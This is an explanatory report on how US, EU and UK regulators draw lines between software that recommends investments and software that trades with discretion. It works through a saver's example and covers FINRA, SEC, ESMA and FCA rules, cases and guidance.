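# Where regulators drew lines between automated advice and automated action

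## From recommendation to trade: the steps and their regulators

Securities regulation governs investments such as shares, bonds and funds, the markets where people trade them, and the firms that advise on them or trade them for others. A firm that makes a sale on a customer's behalf takes on more duties than one that only suggests the sale. Software can now do both, often within one program, so regulators have had to decide when it stops advising and starts acting.

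In the United States, that task falls mainly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that writes and enforces the rules for securities markets, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that, as the law firm Orrick explains, oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises financial firms, supervises them and writes rules on how they treat customers. In the European Union, national authorities such as the Central Bank of Ireland authorise and inspect firms, while the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tries to make their practices consistent. In February 2026, for example, ESMA (2026) published a briefing on computer-driven trading because supervision had diverged between countries. The Central Bank of Ireland drew Irish firms' attention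 to it in April with its notice *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

Each of these bodies drew several lines between advice and action, to protect clients and to keep markets orderly.

### One saver and three settings

Suppose a saver's $20,000 account holds 200 units of a share fund at $100 each. A program reviews the account and proposes selling 40% of the holding, or 80 units, for $8,000 and using the money to buy 160 units of a bond fund at $50 each. Both are exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell on an exchange like shares. The program can run in any of three settings.

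- It shows the idea. The saver reads the proposal and, if persuaded, opens a broker's app and enters both orders by hand.
- It prepares the order for approval. The program fills in both orders and holds them until the saver gives an approval, meaning a confirmation of that specific action before the program carries it out.
- It trades by itself. The saver has granted authority in advance, and the program sells and buys without asking. Such authority to decide trades for a client is called discretion, and the client's written grant of it, with its limits, is a mandate.

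The settings correspond to three of the five human roles that *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the FCA's board, used to sort AI systems in retail finance. At the low end of the scale, a person operates the AI as a tool or plans with it. Higher up, the person is a consultant who receives the AI's recommendations, then an approver who authorises what the AI has prepared, and finally an observer who watches while the AI acts within agreed limits. Mills did not expect every service to move all the way up the scale. The danger with a consultant is that the person relies too heavily on the recommendation, whereas with an observer it is harder to establish what the person consented to and who owes redress for a bad result.

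The scale has no legal force. According to Mills, how the law treats a system depends on what the system may do, how much it decides for itself and where in the process a human gives approval.

### From the saver's facts to the finished trade

Seven steps separate the saver's circumstances from a completed trade, and software can perform every one of them.

| Step | Program shows the idea | Program prepares the order | Program trades by itself |
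|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the client's facts | Software | Software | Software |
| Recommend | Software | Software | Software |
| Decide | Saver | Saver | Software |
| Set the order's terms | Saver | Software, subject to approval | Software |
| Send the order | Saver | Software, after approval | Software |
| Execute it | Broker and exchange | Broker and exchange | Broker and exchange |
| Monitor the result | Saver | Saver, software or both | Software, with the saver checking |

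Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, have handled the early steps for years. The SEC's staff described the usual sequence in February 2017 guidance, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a law firm's collection of regulators' documents. The client fills in an online form, and the program builds a portfolio from the answers and then manages the account. The staff found that some programs used little more than the client's age, income and financial goals, and that some forms gave the client no room to explain an answer.

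Programs differ most visibly in what they recommend. FINRA's *Report on Digital Investment Advice*, published in 2016 and also in the Morgan Lewis collection, cites a comparison by the research firm Cerulli Associates of how seven client-facing tools allocated the retirement savings of the same imaginary 27-year-old. The tools put between 51% and 90% of the savings in shares. If that investor held only shares, as the saver in the example does, one tool's advice would mean selling a tenth of the holding and another's would mean selling almost half. A different program would likewise have produced a different figure from the 40% in the example.

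Deciding is a separate step from recommending, even when a single tap on a phone covers both. FINRA's 2016 account of the "investment advice value chain" left out the decision. The chain ran from customer profiling through asset allocation and portfolio selection to trade execution, followed by rebalancing (trading to bring a portfolio back to its target mix), tax-loss harvesting (selling investments at a loss to cut a tax bill) and portfolio analysis. FINRA was describing what tools do, so the omission hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal in law because many of the duties that protect clients depend on who decides.

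Next, a person or a program has to turn the decision into an order, because an exchange cannot process "sell 40%". ESMA (2026) lists the choices that an algorithm may make here: whether to start the order at all, when, at what price, in what quantity, and how to manage it once it is in the market. These choices affect the saver's money. Suppose the program sends both orders at once and the share fund sells at $98 instead of $100. The sale raises $7,840, but 160 bond units still cost $8,000, so the account is $160 short. A better program waits for the sale to go through, then buys 156 units with the proceeds.

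The order must then reach the exchange. Market access is the ability to send orders there, directly or through a broker's connection, and savers nearly always use a broker's. Execution happens when the exchange matches the order with someone willing to take the other side. The saver's program has less control over execution than over any other step. Computers were matching orders long before anyone talked about robo-advisers.

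Monitoring can start the sequence again. After the trade, the account holds 60% shares and 40% bonds. If the share fund then rises by a fifth while the bond fund stays flat, shares make up about 64%, and a program set to keep a 60/40 mix would need another trade to restore it. A saver who lets the program trade by itself has therefore agreed to a series of trades, most of which no one has yet considered. In 2017 the SEC's staff suggested that robo-advisers warn clients that the algorithm might rebalance more often than they expect, or without regard to market conditions.

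### Brokers and advisers

Different firms often carry out different steps, and US law sorts the firms into two main kinds. Schock, writing as the SEC's director of investor education, describes both in *Which Financial Professional is Best for You?* A broker carries out a customer's orders and charges a commission on each trade, while an investment adviser gives continuing advice, watches the investments and charges a yearly percentage of the account. Schock's example prices were $50 to $100 for a $5,000 purchase through a broker, and 1.5% a year for an adviser. At those rates, the saver would pay a broker $160 to $320 for the sale and purchase together, or an adviser $300 a year however many trades took place. Many US brokers have since dropped commissions on online trades in shares and exchange-traded funds, but the older prices help explain why the law treats the two businesses differently,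 since a broker who depends on commissions earns more when the customer trades more.

The legal definitions of broker and investment adviser depend on what a firm does. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a broker is anyone in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". According to the SEC's *Guide to Broker-Dealer Registration* (2008), a firm may have to register if it takes part in important stages of a transaction, such as soliciting, negotiating or executing it, if its pay depends on the size or outcome of the deal, or if it handles other people's money or securities. The guide lists operators of electronic trading platforms among those who should check whether they need to register. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone who is in the business of advising others about securities for compensation.

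Many brokers already gave advice when Congress passed the 1940 Act, so Congress excluded a broker from the definition of an adviser if the advice is "solely incidental" to the brokerage business and the broker receives no special compensation for it. How much advice counts as incidental has been disputed ever since. Before the SEC set out its reading in the Federal Register (2019), state regulators told it that the exclusion should cover only very limited advice. The financial planning commentator Michael Kitces went further, arguing that advice is incidental only if it happens by chance, follows from the sale of a product, or comes without any intent to advise. The SEC did not accept so narrow a reading. It illustrated its own reading with two services that software performs well, exercising discretion over customers' accounts and monitoring those accounts.

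Robo-advisers are regulated mostly as advisers. In 2017 the SEC's staff described them as typically registered investment advisers that manage accounts with discretion, and used "robo-adviser" to mean the firm and its program together. That usage reflects the law, under which a program cannot register or owe a duty, so the obligations fall on a firm. Often they fall on two, because a firm that offers a robo-adviser may be affiliated with a broker that executes its recommendations, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers notes. The adviser's program then handles the saver's information, the recommendation, the decision and the monitoring, and the broker executes the order. In 2026 some retail brokers began to admit AI agents, which act through tools and accounts as well as producing text. Neither kind of firm quite fits these agents, because the customer may bring one from outside.

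### Which texts bind

Regulators write many kinds of document about software, but only some are binding. In the United States, the statutes rank highest, namely the Acts of 1934 and 1940. The rules that the SEC's commissioners adopt rank below the statutes but have the full force of law, as the securities lawyer Lofchie notes. FINRA's rules bind its member brokers but not firms that are only investment advisers.

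The SEC's staff also publish guidance, which has a lower standing. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, restated this position in September 2018, and the National Law Review reported that staff views in any form are "nonbinding and create no enforceable legal rights or obligations". These views include the 2017 robo-adviser guidance and the advice that SEC staff give callers by telephone. FINRA likewise stated that its 2016 report created no new legal requirements. The 2019 reading of "solely incidental" has more weight than a staff paper because the commissioners themselves adopted it, but it interprets the 1940 Act without adding to its text.

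In the EU, the main statute for investment firms is MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, which takes effect through laws that each member state passes. The detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm are in Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), a regulation that applies directly in every member state. ESMA's 2026 briefing explains both but is not binding. It is also not subject to the "comply or explain" procedure for ESMA's formal guidelines, under which a national authority must say whether it will follow the text and, if not, why.

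Non-binding papers still matter, because the American statutes predate electronic computers and much of what regulators have written about software specifically is guidance. Inspectors also work from it. ESMA encouraged national authorities to use its briefing when they authorise firms and visit their offices. In September 2017, seven months after the staff guidance on robo-advisers, SEC examiners were sending advisers a long request for information. They asked whether each platform used artificial intelligence or machine learning, whether the adviser had discretion over each client's account, and when the firm had suspended trading. Ignoring guidance does not in itself break a rule, but a firm that does so will probably have to answer questions based on it.

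### Protecting clients and protecting markets

The rules that protect clients are based on a relationship in which the saver trusts someone to make a decision or advise on one, and may not be able to judge the result. An adviser therefore owes the client a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the client's best interests. The SEC's staff made clear in 2017 that this duty also applies to advisers who work through an algorithm. Part of the duty is suitability, which means the advice has to fit the client's finances and aims. The firm's responsibility under these rules depends on who decides. A firm that only makes a suggestion is responsible for that suggestion, while a firm whose program makes the decisions is responsible for everything the program does in the account.

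Market rules, by contrast, apply to orders, even when there is no client. A firm that trades only its own money has nobody to advise, yet ESMA considers such firms the most likely to engage in algorithmic trading, in which a computer algorithm sets at least one term of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. After a flash crash, a sudden plunge in prices, hit the Nordic stock markets in 2022, ESMA and the national authorities responded with a joint review in 2024 of pre-trade controls, the automatic checks an order must pass before it reaches a market. ESMA's reason was that erroneous orders threaten the stability of markets as well as the firm that sends them.

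The saver's program can thus count as advising under one set of rules and as acting under the other. When it only shows the idea, the firm behind it may owe duties for a recommendation, but under ESMA's reading an algorithm that merely informs a trader is not algorithmic trading, as long as the execution is not algorithmic either. When it prepares the order, the saver still decides and the firm has no discretion, but the program has set the quantity, and in ESMA's view human approval does not change that. When it trades by itself, both sets of rules are relevant. The duties under the market rules fall on the investment firm that handles the order, never on the saver.

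Market rules matter to ordinary savers because firms run one program across many accounts. An $8,000 order will not disturb an exchange, but if the program produced the same sell decision for 100,000 similar accounts on the same morning, it would send $800 million of sell orders in a single fund. FINRA warned in 2016 that a badly designed or coded algorithm can produce results that deviate systematically and harm many investors at once. FINRA was concerned about the investors, but at that scale the same fault would also be a problem for the exchange.

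## When software output counts as a recommendation

A recommendation is a suggestion to a particular customer to buy, sell or hold an investment. Whoever makes one takes on duties, above all to ensure that it suits the customer. A firm plainly makes a recommendation if its program tells a saver to sell 80 units of a share fund and buy 160 units of a bond fund, but not if the program just shows a chart of both funds' past prices. Regulators have had more trouble classifying output between these two cases, such as filters, rankings, alerts and suggested mixes of assets.

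### Advisers and publishers in the United States

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act defines which businesses are advisers, while FINRA's test determines whether a particular message from a broker is a recommendation.

The Act's definition covers advice on whether to buy or sell a security, including advice through publications. Congress excluded publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". Without that exclusion, a newspaper with a share-tipping column would have to register.

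The exclusion reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe published investment newsletters. The SEC had revoked his company's registration as an adviser after his criminal convictions, and it went to court to stop the newsletters as well. The Court held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion, so Lowe was not an adviser under the Act and the SEC's order against him could not justify a ban on future issues. The majority reasoned that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalised advice and, with free speech in mind, had not meant to license the press. Three other justices agreed with the result but would have based it directly on the constitutional right of free speech.

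A publication still has to be genuine. The Court distinguished disinterested commentary from promotion by a tout, a person who talks up a share for hidden gain, and regular publications from bulletins timed to market events. In a case that tested these limits, the SEC charged an internet stock-picker named Park with fraud under the Act, alleging that he had taken undisclosed payment to promote a company's shares. Park argued that he was not an adviser because he gave no personalised advice, but the trial court refused to dismiss the case.

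A program that shows every subscriber the same model portfolio on the first of each month is much like Lowe's newsletter. If the program adjusts the portfolio to each subscriber's age and holdings, its operator has a much weaker claim to be a publisher.

### Brokers and the call to action

NASD Regulation, part of the organisation that later became FINRA, issued the leading text for brokers, *Notice to Members 01-23*, in 2001. Firms and regulators were still arguing over whether the suitability rule should apply online. The notice settled that the rule applied to every recommendation, electronic or not.

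Whether a message is a "recommendation" depends on all the facts and circumstances, especially the message's content, context and presentation. NASD Regulation declined to set a bright-line rule. The test is objective, so a firm cannot avoid it by citing its own intentions. An important factor is whether a customer would reasonably see the message as a "call to action". The more closely a message is tailored to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

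In the notice's examples, a broker can offer a library of research reports, even reports with buy ratings, without making a recommendation. It can also offer a tool that lists every company in a sector with 25% annual earnings growth, provided the tool does not favour shares the broker trades in or rates as a buy, and send price alerts to customers who sign up for them. A broker does make a recommendation when it sends particular customers a pop-up encouraging them to buy a security, or when its tool uses a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance to produce a list of securities to buy or sell. It also makes one when its program analyses a customer's online activity, with or without the customer's knowledge, and then sends the customer a specific suggestion.

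A tool can start making recommendations partway through a session. If it tells a saver to hold 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, it has named only asset classes, and NASD Regulation did not think such a mix triggered the suitability rule. If the next screen lists the funds to sell and buy to reach that mix, the two screens together could be a recommendation. Similarly, a research report sent at the customer's request may fall outside the rule, but that changes if the broker attaches a note urging the customer to act on it.

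A disclaimer does not stop a broker's message from being a recommendation if customers would reasonably take it as one. NASD Regulation still encouraged firms to explain the limits of their tools, because a clear statement that information is general can help show that it is.

Whether a broker has made a recommendation still depends on the facts and circumstances. In its questions and answers on Rule 2111, the current suitability rule, FINRA leaves "recommendation" undefined but confirms that advice to hold a security counts as one. The SEC took the same approach in Regulation Best Interest, the 2019 rule that now governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers.

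### Five tests in the European Union

EU law begins with a definition. Under MiFID II, investment advice means giving a client a personal recommendation about one or more transactions in financial instruments, whether the client asked for it or not. Anyone who does this professionally generally needs authorisation. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) splits the definition into five tests, and a service is investment advice only if it meets all of them:

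- The firm makes a recommendation, as opposed to giving information.
- The recommendation concerns a transaction in a particular financial instrument.
- The firm presents it as suitable for the person, or bases it on the person's circumstances.
- It does not go exclusively to the public.
- The person receives it as an investor or potential investor, or as an agent for one.

Information consists of facts and figures, whereas a recommendation contains an element of suggestion, which may be implicit. ESMA's examples include telling a client that one preselected product is "best in class" and has won several awards, or that investors with similar characteristics and needs are buying a certain product. Whether a message counts as a recommendation can also depend on earlier messages. An alert that a share has reached €50 is normally information, but if the firm previously recommended buying at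 €50, ESMA treats the alert as a step in that recommendation.

The transaction can be a purchase, a sale or a decision to hold, and the firm need not name a price or a date. Advice to prefer bonds to shares, or Japan to Europe, is "generic" and normally falls outside the definition, unless it leads up to advice on a specific instrument. A firm that tells a client that shares A, B and C are equally suitable has given investment advice, even though it leaves the choice to the client.

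The personal element is the one that firms most often try to avoid. A firm that presents a product as suitable meets this test even if it knows the product is unsuitable, in which case it also breaks the suitability rules. A firm that collects a client's details and ignores them can still meet the test if the client could reasonably expect it to take them into account. ESMA accepts some limits on that expectation. For example, a person who gave a bank details for a mortgage could not reasonably assume that the bank considers them when they later trade through its online execution-only service.

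ESMA gives two examples of fund websites that differ in one feature. The first site offers five funds, ranging from very defensive to very offensive, in a neutral layout. It includes a tool that simulates how each fund might perform, and it makes clear that clients must choose for themselves. ESMA classes this as an execution service. The second site adds a button labelled "Find out which fund is suitable for you", which leads to questions about goals, time horizon, risk tolerance and sustainability. The site then highlights one or more funds with the words "these funds might be suitable for you". ESMA classes this as investment advice.

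ESMA gives disclaimers little weight, as its example of an imaginary influencer shows. He opens a live session by telling viewers not to treat his opinions as investment advice. A follower asks whether to buy more of a share that has fallen 15% since he praised it. He answers that she is young, has money left to invest and can take some risk, so it makes sense to keep buying. ESMA concludes that this reply is investment advice. It reaches the opposite conclusion about his remark in the same session that all existing holders should be patient, because he did not present it as suitable for anyone in particular or base it on anyone's circumstances.

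### Guidance, targeted support and advice in the United Kingdom

After Brexit, the UK kept the EU's concept of a personal recommendation, which marks where regulated advice begins for most authorised investment firms. People without authorisation face a wider definition, which covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment even if it is not personal. Information and explanation that leave the customer to choose count as guidance, not regulated advice.

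That left a large gap between explaining investments in general and giving one person full advice. The FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million consumers. It responded with targeted support, which the FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) set out in near-final form that December. The FCA's board finalised the rules on 26 February 2026. Firms could apply for permission from 2 March, and the regime began on 6 April.

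A firm that provides targeted support groups consumers by common characteristics and designs a ready-made suggestion for each group. The law firm A&O Shearman describes it as a one-off service with no ongoing assessment of suitability. Another law firm, Linklaters, says firms do not have to monitor how individual customers fare after receiving a suggestion. But firms must label the service as targeted support whenever they make a suggestion, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA near-final rules on new targeted support*.

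A firm might define a group as people in their thirties with £20,000 in cash and no investments, and suggest the same diversified fund to all of them. This comes close to the "people like you" message that ESMA treats as an implicit recommendation. The UK has made such suggestions a separate regulated activity with lighter duties, so a British firm with the right permission can make them openly.

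In its consultation *Simplifying the pensions and investment advice rules* (2026), which ran from March to May, the FCA also proposed changes to make basic forms of personal advice easier to offer.

### Five hard cases

The table gives the likely answer for five kinds of output. The US column covers brokers, except in the last row, where the operator is usually not a broker.

| Output | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
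|---|---|---|---|
| Screener using the customer's own filters | Not a recommendation | Not advice | Guidance |
| Ranked list | Depends on who sets the criteria and how the firm presents it | Normally not advice if public; may be if sent to a client | Depends on whether it is personal |
| Push notification | Recommendation if it urges a chosen customer to trade | Advice if it suggests a product as suitable for the client | Advice, or targeted support if the firm has permission |
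| Suggestion not to buy | Unclear for brokers | Advice if personal | Probably advice if personal |
| General-purpose chatbot's answer | Unsettled | May meet all five tests | Not regulated advice, in the FCA's view |

ESMA considered a firm that lets clients screen its hundreds of funds. A client selects share funds, then the technology sector, then the highest risk score, 7, until only one fund remains. The firm has not made a recommendation, because the client chose every filter and the firm did not steer those choices. The screener would be much harder to defend if the firm preselected some filters or quietly left out funds that earn it less. NASD Regulation also required this kind of neutrality in its own screener example.

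When a customer sorts funds by five-year return, the ranking reflects the customer's criterion. A "funds of the month" list reflects the firm's judgement, but ESMA would not normally treat one on a public web page as investment advice, because it is not aimed at anyone in particular. That may change if the firm sends the list to selected clients. If a program ranks funds by how well they match a saver's questionnaire answers, the result is personal, and the firm is very probably giving advice in all three jurisdictions. Under EU rules, even a public list must be fair, clear and not misleading.

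A push notification that reads "Your share fund fell 5% today" is information if the saver asked for price alerts. When a firm sends a customer specific information about a security without a request, NASD Regulation expects the firm to review the circumstances carefully, whether an employee or a computer program decided to send it. A notification that investors like the saver are buying a named bond fund goes further toward a recommendation, because it names a product and gives the saver a personal reason to choose it. If the program then placed the trade without asking the saver, the firm would be exercising discretion.

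Suppose a saver asks a firm's program about a fund and it replies, "Given your age, avoid this one." ESMA counts advice not to buy as a personal recommendation if it meets the other tests. The American broker rules fit this case less well. The 2001 rule covered recommendations to purchase, sell or exchange a security, and Rule 2111 adds recommendations to hold, but a person who doesn't buy a fund does none of these. The Investment Advisers Act fits better, since advice about whether to buy a security naturally includes advice against buying it. In the UK, the reply is hard to treat as mere guidance because it gives a view on the merits of buying a particular investment.

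Suppose the saver describes the account to a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether to move 40% of it into a named bond fund. The chatbot says yes and cites the saver's age. In form, this answer is very close to the influencer's reply to Andrea. It names an instrument, suggests a transaction, refers to the saver's circumstances and goes to one person. ESMA intends its briefing to help supervisors judge unregulated businesses as well as authorised firms, so the lack of a licence does not determine whether the answer counts as investment advice. It remains uncertain whether the operator provides investment advice as a professional service or a general tool that people happen to use this way.

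The FCA stated in its March 2026 report on the regulatory perimeter that people who use general-purpose chatbots for financial decisions are not receiving regulated advice and lack the usual protections if things go wrong. But a model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside the perimeter, which separates activities that need authorisation from those that do not.

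In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, published in the UK adviser trade press, Fatchett put requests for financial advice to several widely available models and argued that the FCA's conclusion needs serious scrutiny. Charlotte Hill, a lawyer at Katten, holds that the legal analysis depends on the function performed, not the technology. She considers a general chatbot very different from a service designed to give regulated advice, but doubts that consumers can always see the difference.

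The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* supports that doubt. In its survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who own or are considering investments, 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and about a third expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. The FCA can more easily apply a definition based on a product's purpose than one based on each conversation, but savers see only the conversation. According to Deloitte, the Mills Review has recommended that the FCA examine these tools within three to six months.

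In the United States, FINRA's test does not apply to an AI company that is not a member broker, but the Investment Advisers Act might. An answer written for one saver is very different from the impersonal newsletter in *Lowe*, and a subscription fee might count as compensation. The company's best argument is that it is in the business of providing a general tool, and *Lowe* does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

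### Steering without recommending: the SEC's 2023 proposal

A trading app can change what customers do without suggesting any particular investment. It can send price updates that draw them back, reward them for referring friends or make trading feel like a game. If none of this counts as a recommendation, the duties attached to recommendations do not apply, even if the app's owner earns more when customers trade more.

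In 2021 the SEC asked for views on features such as price notifications and received more than 2,300 comments. The university-based Pace Investor Rights Clinic argued that price notifications prompt people to check their portfolios and trade more often than is good for them. It reported that many people it surveyed believed such features influenced their decisions. The association of North American state securities regulators asked for guidance on when these messages become recommendations, and wanted it to focus on how technology affects investors' behaviour. The broker Robinhood replied that existing rules already dealt with conflicts of interest through disclosure, and pointed out that the SEC had expressly left self-directed trading like its own outside Regulation Best Interest.

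The SEC responded in July 2023 by proposing rules that did not depend on the word "recommendation". The commissioners approved the proposal for public comment by three votes to two, according to JD Supra. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) applied the rules to "covered technology", meaning any algorithm, model or similar process that optimises for, predicts, guides, forecasts or directs investment-related behaviour or outcomes. This included nudges and prompts, and the behaviour could be trading more often or referring a friend. The definition excluded a page showing an account balance and a chatbot that only reset passwords.

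Firms would have had to examine each use of such technology with investors, identify conflicts of interest and determine whether any put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. They would then have had to eliminate those conflicts or neutralise their effect, and telling the investor about them would not have been enough.

When the SEC (2023) announced the proposal, Gary Gensler, then its chair, argued that models increasingly able to make predictions about individuals could be optimised for the firm instead of the customer. In the proposal, the SEC raised the same concern about scale that FINRA had raised in 2016, but applied it to conflicts of interest. It also said that disclosure works badly when a system is complex and keeps changing, because an accurate explanation would be long, technical and soon out of date.

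The most concrete example given for a new rule was the SEC's 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab. The SEC had alleged that Schwab's "no fee" robo-adviser held preset amounts of cash because those amounts guaranteed revenue to an affiliate, while the marketing described a disciplined method of building portfolios. The example is weaker support than it appears, because robo-advisers already owe their clients a fiduciary duty and the SEC had dealt with the case under existing law. Apps that steer customers without recommending anything were a stronger reason for a new rule.

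Critics mainly objected to the breadth of the definition. The *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023) from the law firm Sidley warned that it went well beyond what most observers would call predictive data analytics. The SEC's own examples support this criticism, since they included a spreadsheet that used past correlations between the business cycle and market returns to recommend a mix of assets, and off-the-shelf software used to draft an advertisement. The SEC had asked in the proposal whether it should limit the rules to technology that gives advice or recommendations. That limit would have met much of the objection, but it would also have excluded apps that only nudge users, and covering those apps was the main thing the proposal added to existing law.

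The SEC withdrew the proposed rules in June 2025, along with several other proposals. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue a final version. Any further attempt would have to start with a new proposal. For now, an American broker that prompts its customers to trade more takes on the duties of Regulation Best Interest only if the prompt amounts to a recommendation.

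## When software acts for the client: discretion and automatic execution

When a program sells units of a share fund without asking the saver, the firm behind it is exercising discretion and may therefore need a different registration or licence.

Automation alone does not amount to discretion. If a saver tells a program to sell 80 units of a fund if the price falls to $95, the sale involves no discretion by the program, even weeks later, because the saver chose the fund, the quantity and the price. A manager who picks the trades and phones them in has discretion, even though no software is involved.

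Under the US Securities Exchange Act, a person exercises investment discretion over an account if they have authority to decide what it buys and sells, or if they make those decisions even though someone else may be responsible for them. The SEC repeated this definition in its 2019 interpretation in the Federal Register. The SEC can add other kinds of influence by rule. By this wording, a firm whose program chose every trade would have discretion even if its terms made the saver responsible for those trades.

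### What a broker must do first

FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* governs brokers that hold this authority. Before the first trade, the customer must authorise the broker's discretion in writing and name the individuals who will exercise it. The firm must then accept the account in writing. The firm or a person it designates must also promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review all discretionary accounts frequently.

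Reviewers look for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's finances and the character of the account. The rule also forbids such trades. A broker who earns commissions gains from every trade and, with discretion, can trade without first persuading the customer.

FINRA wrote this procedure for human brokers. The customer has to name individuals, which excludes a program. Approving each order also becomes difficult at scale. If 100,000 accounts each sold one fund and bought another on the same morning, the firm would have 200,000 orders to approve. The rule requires prompt approval of orders the firm has already entered, so this check could expose a faulty program but might come too late to stop the first trades.

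The rule lets a broker choose the time and price without any of these steps if the customer orders the purchase or sale of a definite amount of a specified security. A saver who says "sell 80 units of the share fund today, whenever you think best" has given such an order. The broker would need written authority for "sell some of the share fund", which leaves the amount open, or "put the money into bonds", which leaves the security open. Discretion over time and price ends with that business day unless the customer signs and dates an instruction that says otherwise, and the broker must record its use on the order ticket. Institutional accounts can leave such orders open for longer.

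The other exception lets a firm treat a customer's silence as consent, but only for moving customers in bulk between money market funds, which hold short-term debt and are where customers often keep spare cash. A firm may do this when two funds merge, for example. It must first send customers a comparison of the two funds' fees and objectives and a prospectus for the new fund, then wait at least 30 days.

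### Why discretion can make a broker an adviser

A broker that follows Rule 3260 may still have to register as an investment adviser, because having discretion over a client's account can disqualify its advice from the "solely incidental" exclusion in the Investment Advisers Act.

When Congress passed the Act in 1940, brokers gave advice in two ways. Customers who paid ordinary commissions also received what a leading study of the time called "brokerage house advice", which included market letters, company analyses, tax information and readings of price charts. Other customers paid a separate fee to the firm's investment advisory department. Of these two kinds of advice, Congress applied the Act only to the second.

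This division worked as long as the form of payment showed which service a customer was buying. By 1999 some brokers had adopted new fees that might count as special compensation, although the SEC thought accounts with these fees were not fundamentally different from traditional brokerage accounts. It proposed a rule to exempt the brokers and, while the proposal was pending, treated them as if the rule already applied. Under the final rule, adopted in April 2005, a broker could charge such fees without becoming an adviser if its advice was solely incidental and it prominently disclosed to customers that the account was a brokerage account.

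The same rule treated discretion more strictly. Since 1978, SEC staff had applied the Act to a broker's discretionary accounts only if nearly all of the firm's accounts were discretionary. The 2005 rule treated each account separately, regardless of how the customer paid or how the firm ran its other accounts. In the accompanying release, the SEC argued that authority to trade without first consulting the client is "qualitatively distinct" from giving advice as part of a brokerage service, because the broker both gives the advice and makes the decision.

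The law firm Morgan Lewis objected that Congress must have known that brokers traded some commission accounts at their own discretion, and would have said so if it had wanted to cover them. The SEC replied that the Act covers such accounts unless the advice is solely incidental. It added that in the 1930s the New York Stock Exchange limited who could exercise discretion and then required its own prior approval. Morgan Lewis saw those measures as ordinary supervision of an accepted practice, and the history fits either reading. The word "incidental" gave the SEC a stronger argument, since a broker that decides what its customer owns is doing much more than helping with a trade.

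The Financial Planning Association challenged the 2005 rule in court. Many of its members were registered advisers, and the rule released competing brokers from duties that those advisers still owed. In *Financial Planning Association v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit struck down the whole rule 2–1. The majority reasoned that Congress had excluded brokers only if they received no special compensation, and that the SEC could not use its power to exempt "other persons" to widen that exclusion.

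The court therefore struck down the provisions on discretion because of a dispute about payment. It had not rejected the SEC's view of discretion, and the agency proposed to reinstate that view in September 2007. In 2011 another federal appeals court found the SEC's reading of "solely incidental" persuasive in *Thomas v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company*. It held that advice meets the test if the broker gives it only in connection with its primary business of selling securities, regardless of the amount or importance of the advice.

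### Unlimited and limited discretion

Under the SEC's current position, which dates from 2019, a broker's advice is solely incidental if it is given in connection with, and is reasonably related to, the broker's primary business of carrying out trades. Unlimited discretion, meaning the ability or authority to buy and sell for customers without consulting them, does not meet this test. The SEC considered such discretion so "comprehensive and continuous" that it makes the relationship primarily advisory.

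Temporary or limited discretion usually leaves a broker outside the Act. The SEC gave seven examples:

- choosing the price or time for a customer's order for a definite amount of a specified security;
- buying or selling, on an isolated or infrequent basis, while the customer is unavailable for a limited period;
- managing cash, for example by moving it from one money market fund to another;
- trading to meet a margin requirement (a demand for collateral on borrowed money) or another obligation that the customer has specified;
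- selling a security at a loss for tax purposes and buying a similar one;
- buying a bond with a specified credit rating and maturity;
- buying or selling a security, or type of security, within specific parameters set by the customer.

The list closely follows one from 2005, when the SEC added that such discretion must not extend to setting the customer's investment objectives or policies. In 2019 the SEC removed wording that had let a broker stand in for an absent customer for up to "a few months", because a period that long might indicate an advisory relationship.

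The SEC explained the last example narrowly in 2005, although that example seems to offer the most room for software because nearly every program works within parameters. A broker could choose a particular security if the client had specified all the material strategic features, such as the type of issuer, amount, maturity and yield. A saver who tells a program to keep the risk moderate has specified none of these.

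A broker can stay within the SEC's list and still need written authority under FINRA Rule 3260. If it sells a bond fund at a loss and chooses a similar replacement, the SEC's fifth example suggests that the trade does not make the firm an adviser. But FINRA's exception does not apply, because the customer did not specify the replacement.

The SEC also limited monitoring. A broker may agree to check an account periodically, say every quarter, and recommend changes, but may not agree to monitor it continuously. A broker that promised customers round-the-clock supervision by software could therefore become an adviser without placing a trade. The SEC acknowledged that limiting brokers' discretion can hurt customers, who may get a worse price while the broker is trying to reach them.

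Many American firms are registered as both broker and adviser, so whether the law treats a firm as one or the other often depends on the account. In December 2018, 363 firms were registered with the SEC as both, and they held more than 90 million of the 140 million customer accounts at brokers. The Advisers Act applies to such a firm only for the accounts in which it provides advisory services or receives compensation that brings it under the Act.

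### Robo-advisers and the line between an account and a fund

The broker exclusion matters little to most robo-advisers, which register as advisers from the start and hold discretion, as in the saver's third setting.

Managing many small accounts in the same way raises a problem under a different statute, the Investment Company Act of 1940, which governs mutual funds and other investment companies. If one program gives thousands of clients the same holdings and trades them together, the clients are in much the same position as fund investors but lack the protections of fund regulation.

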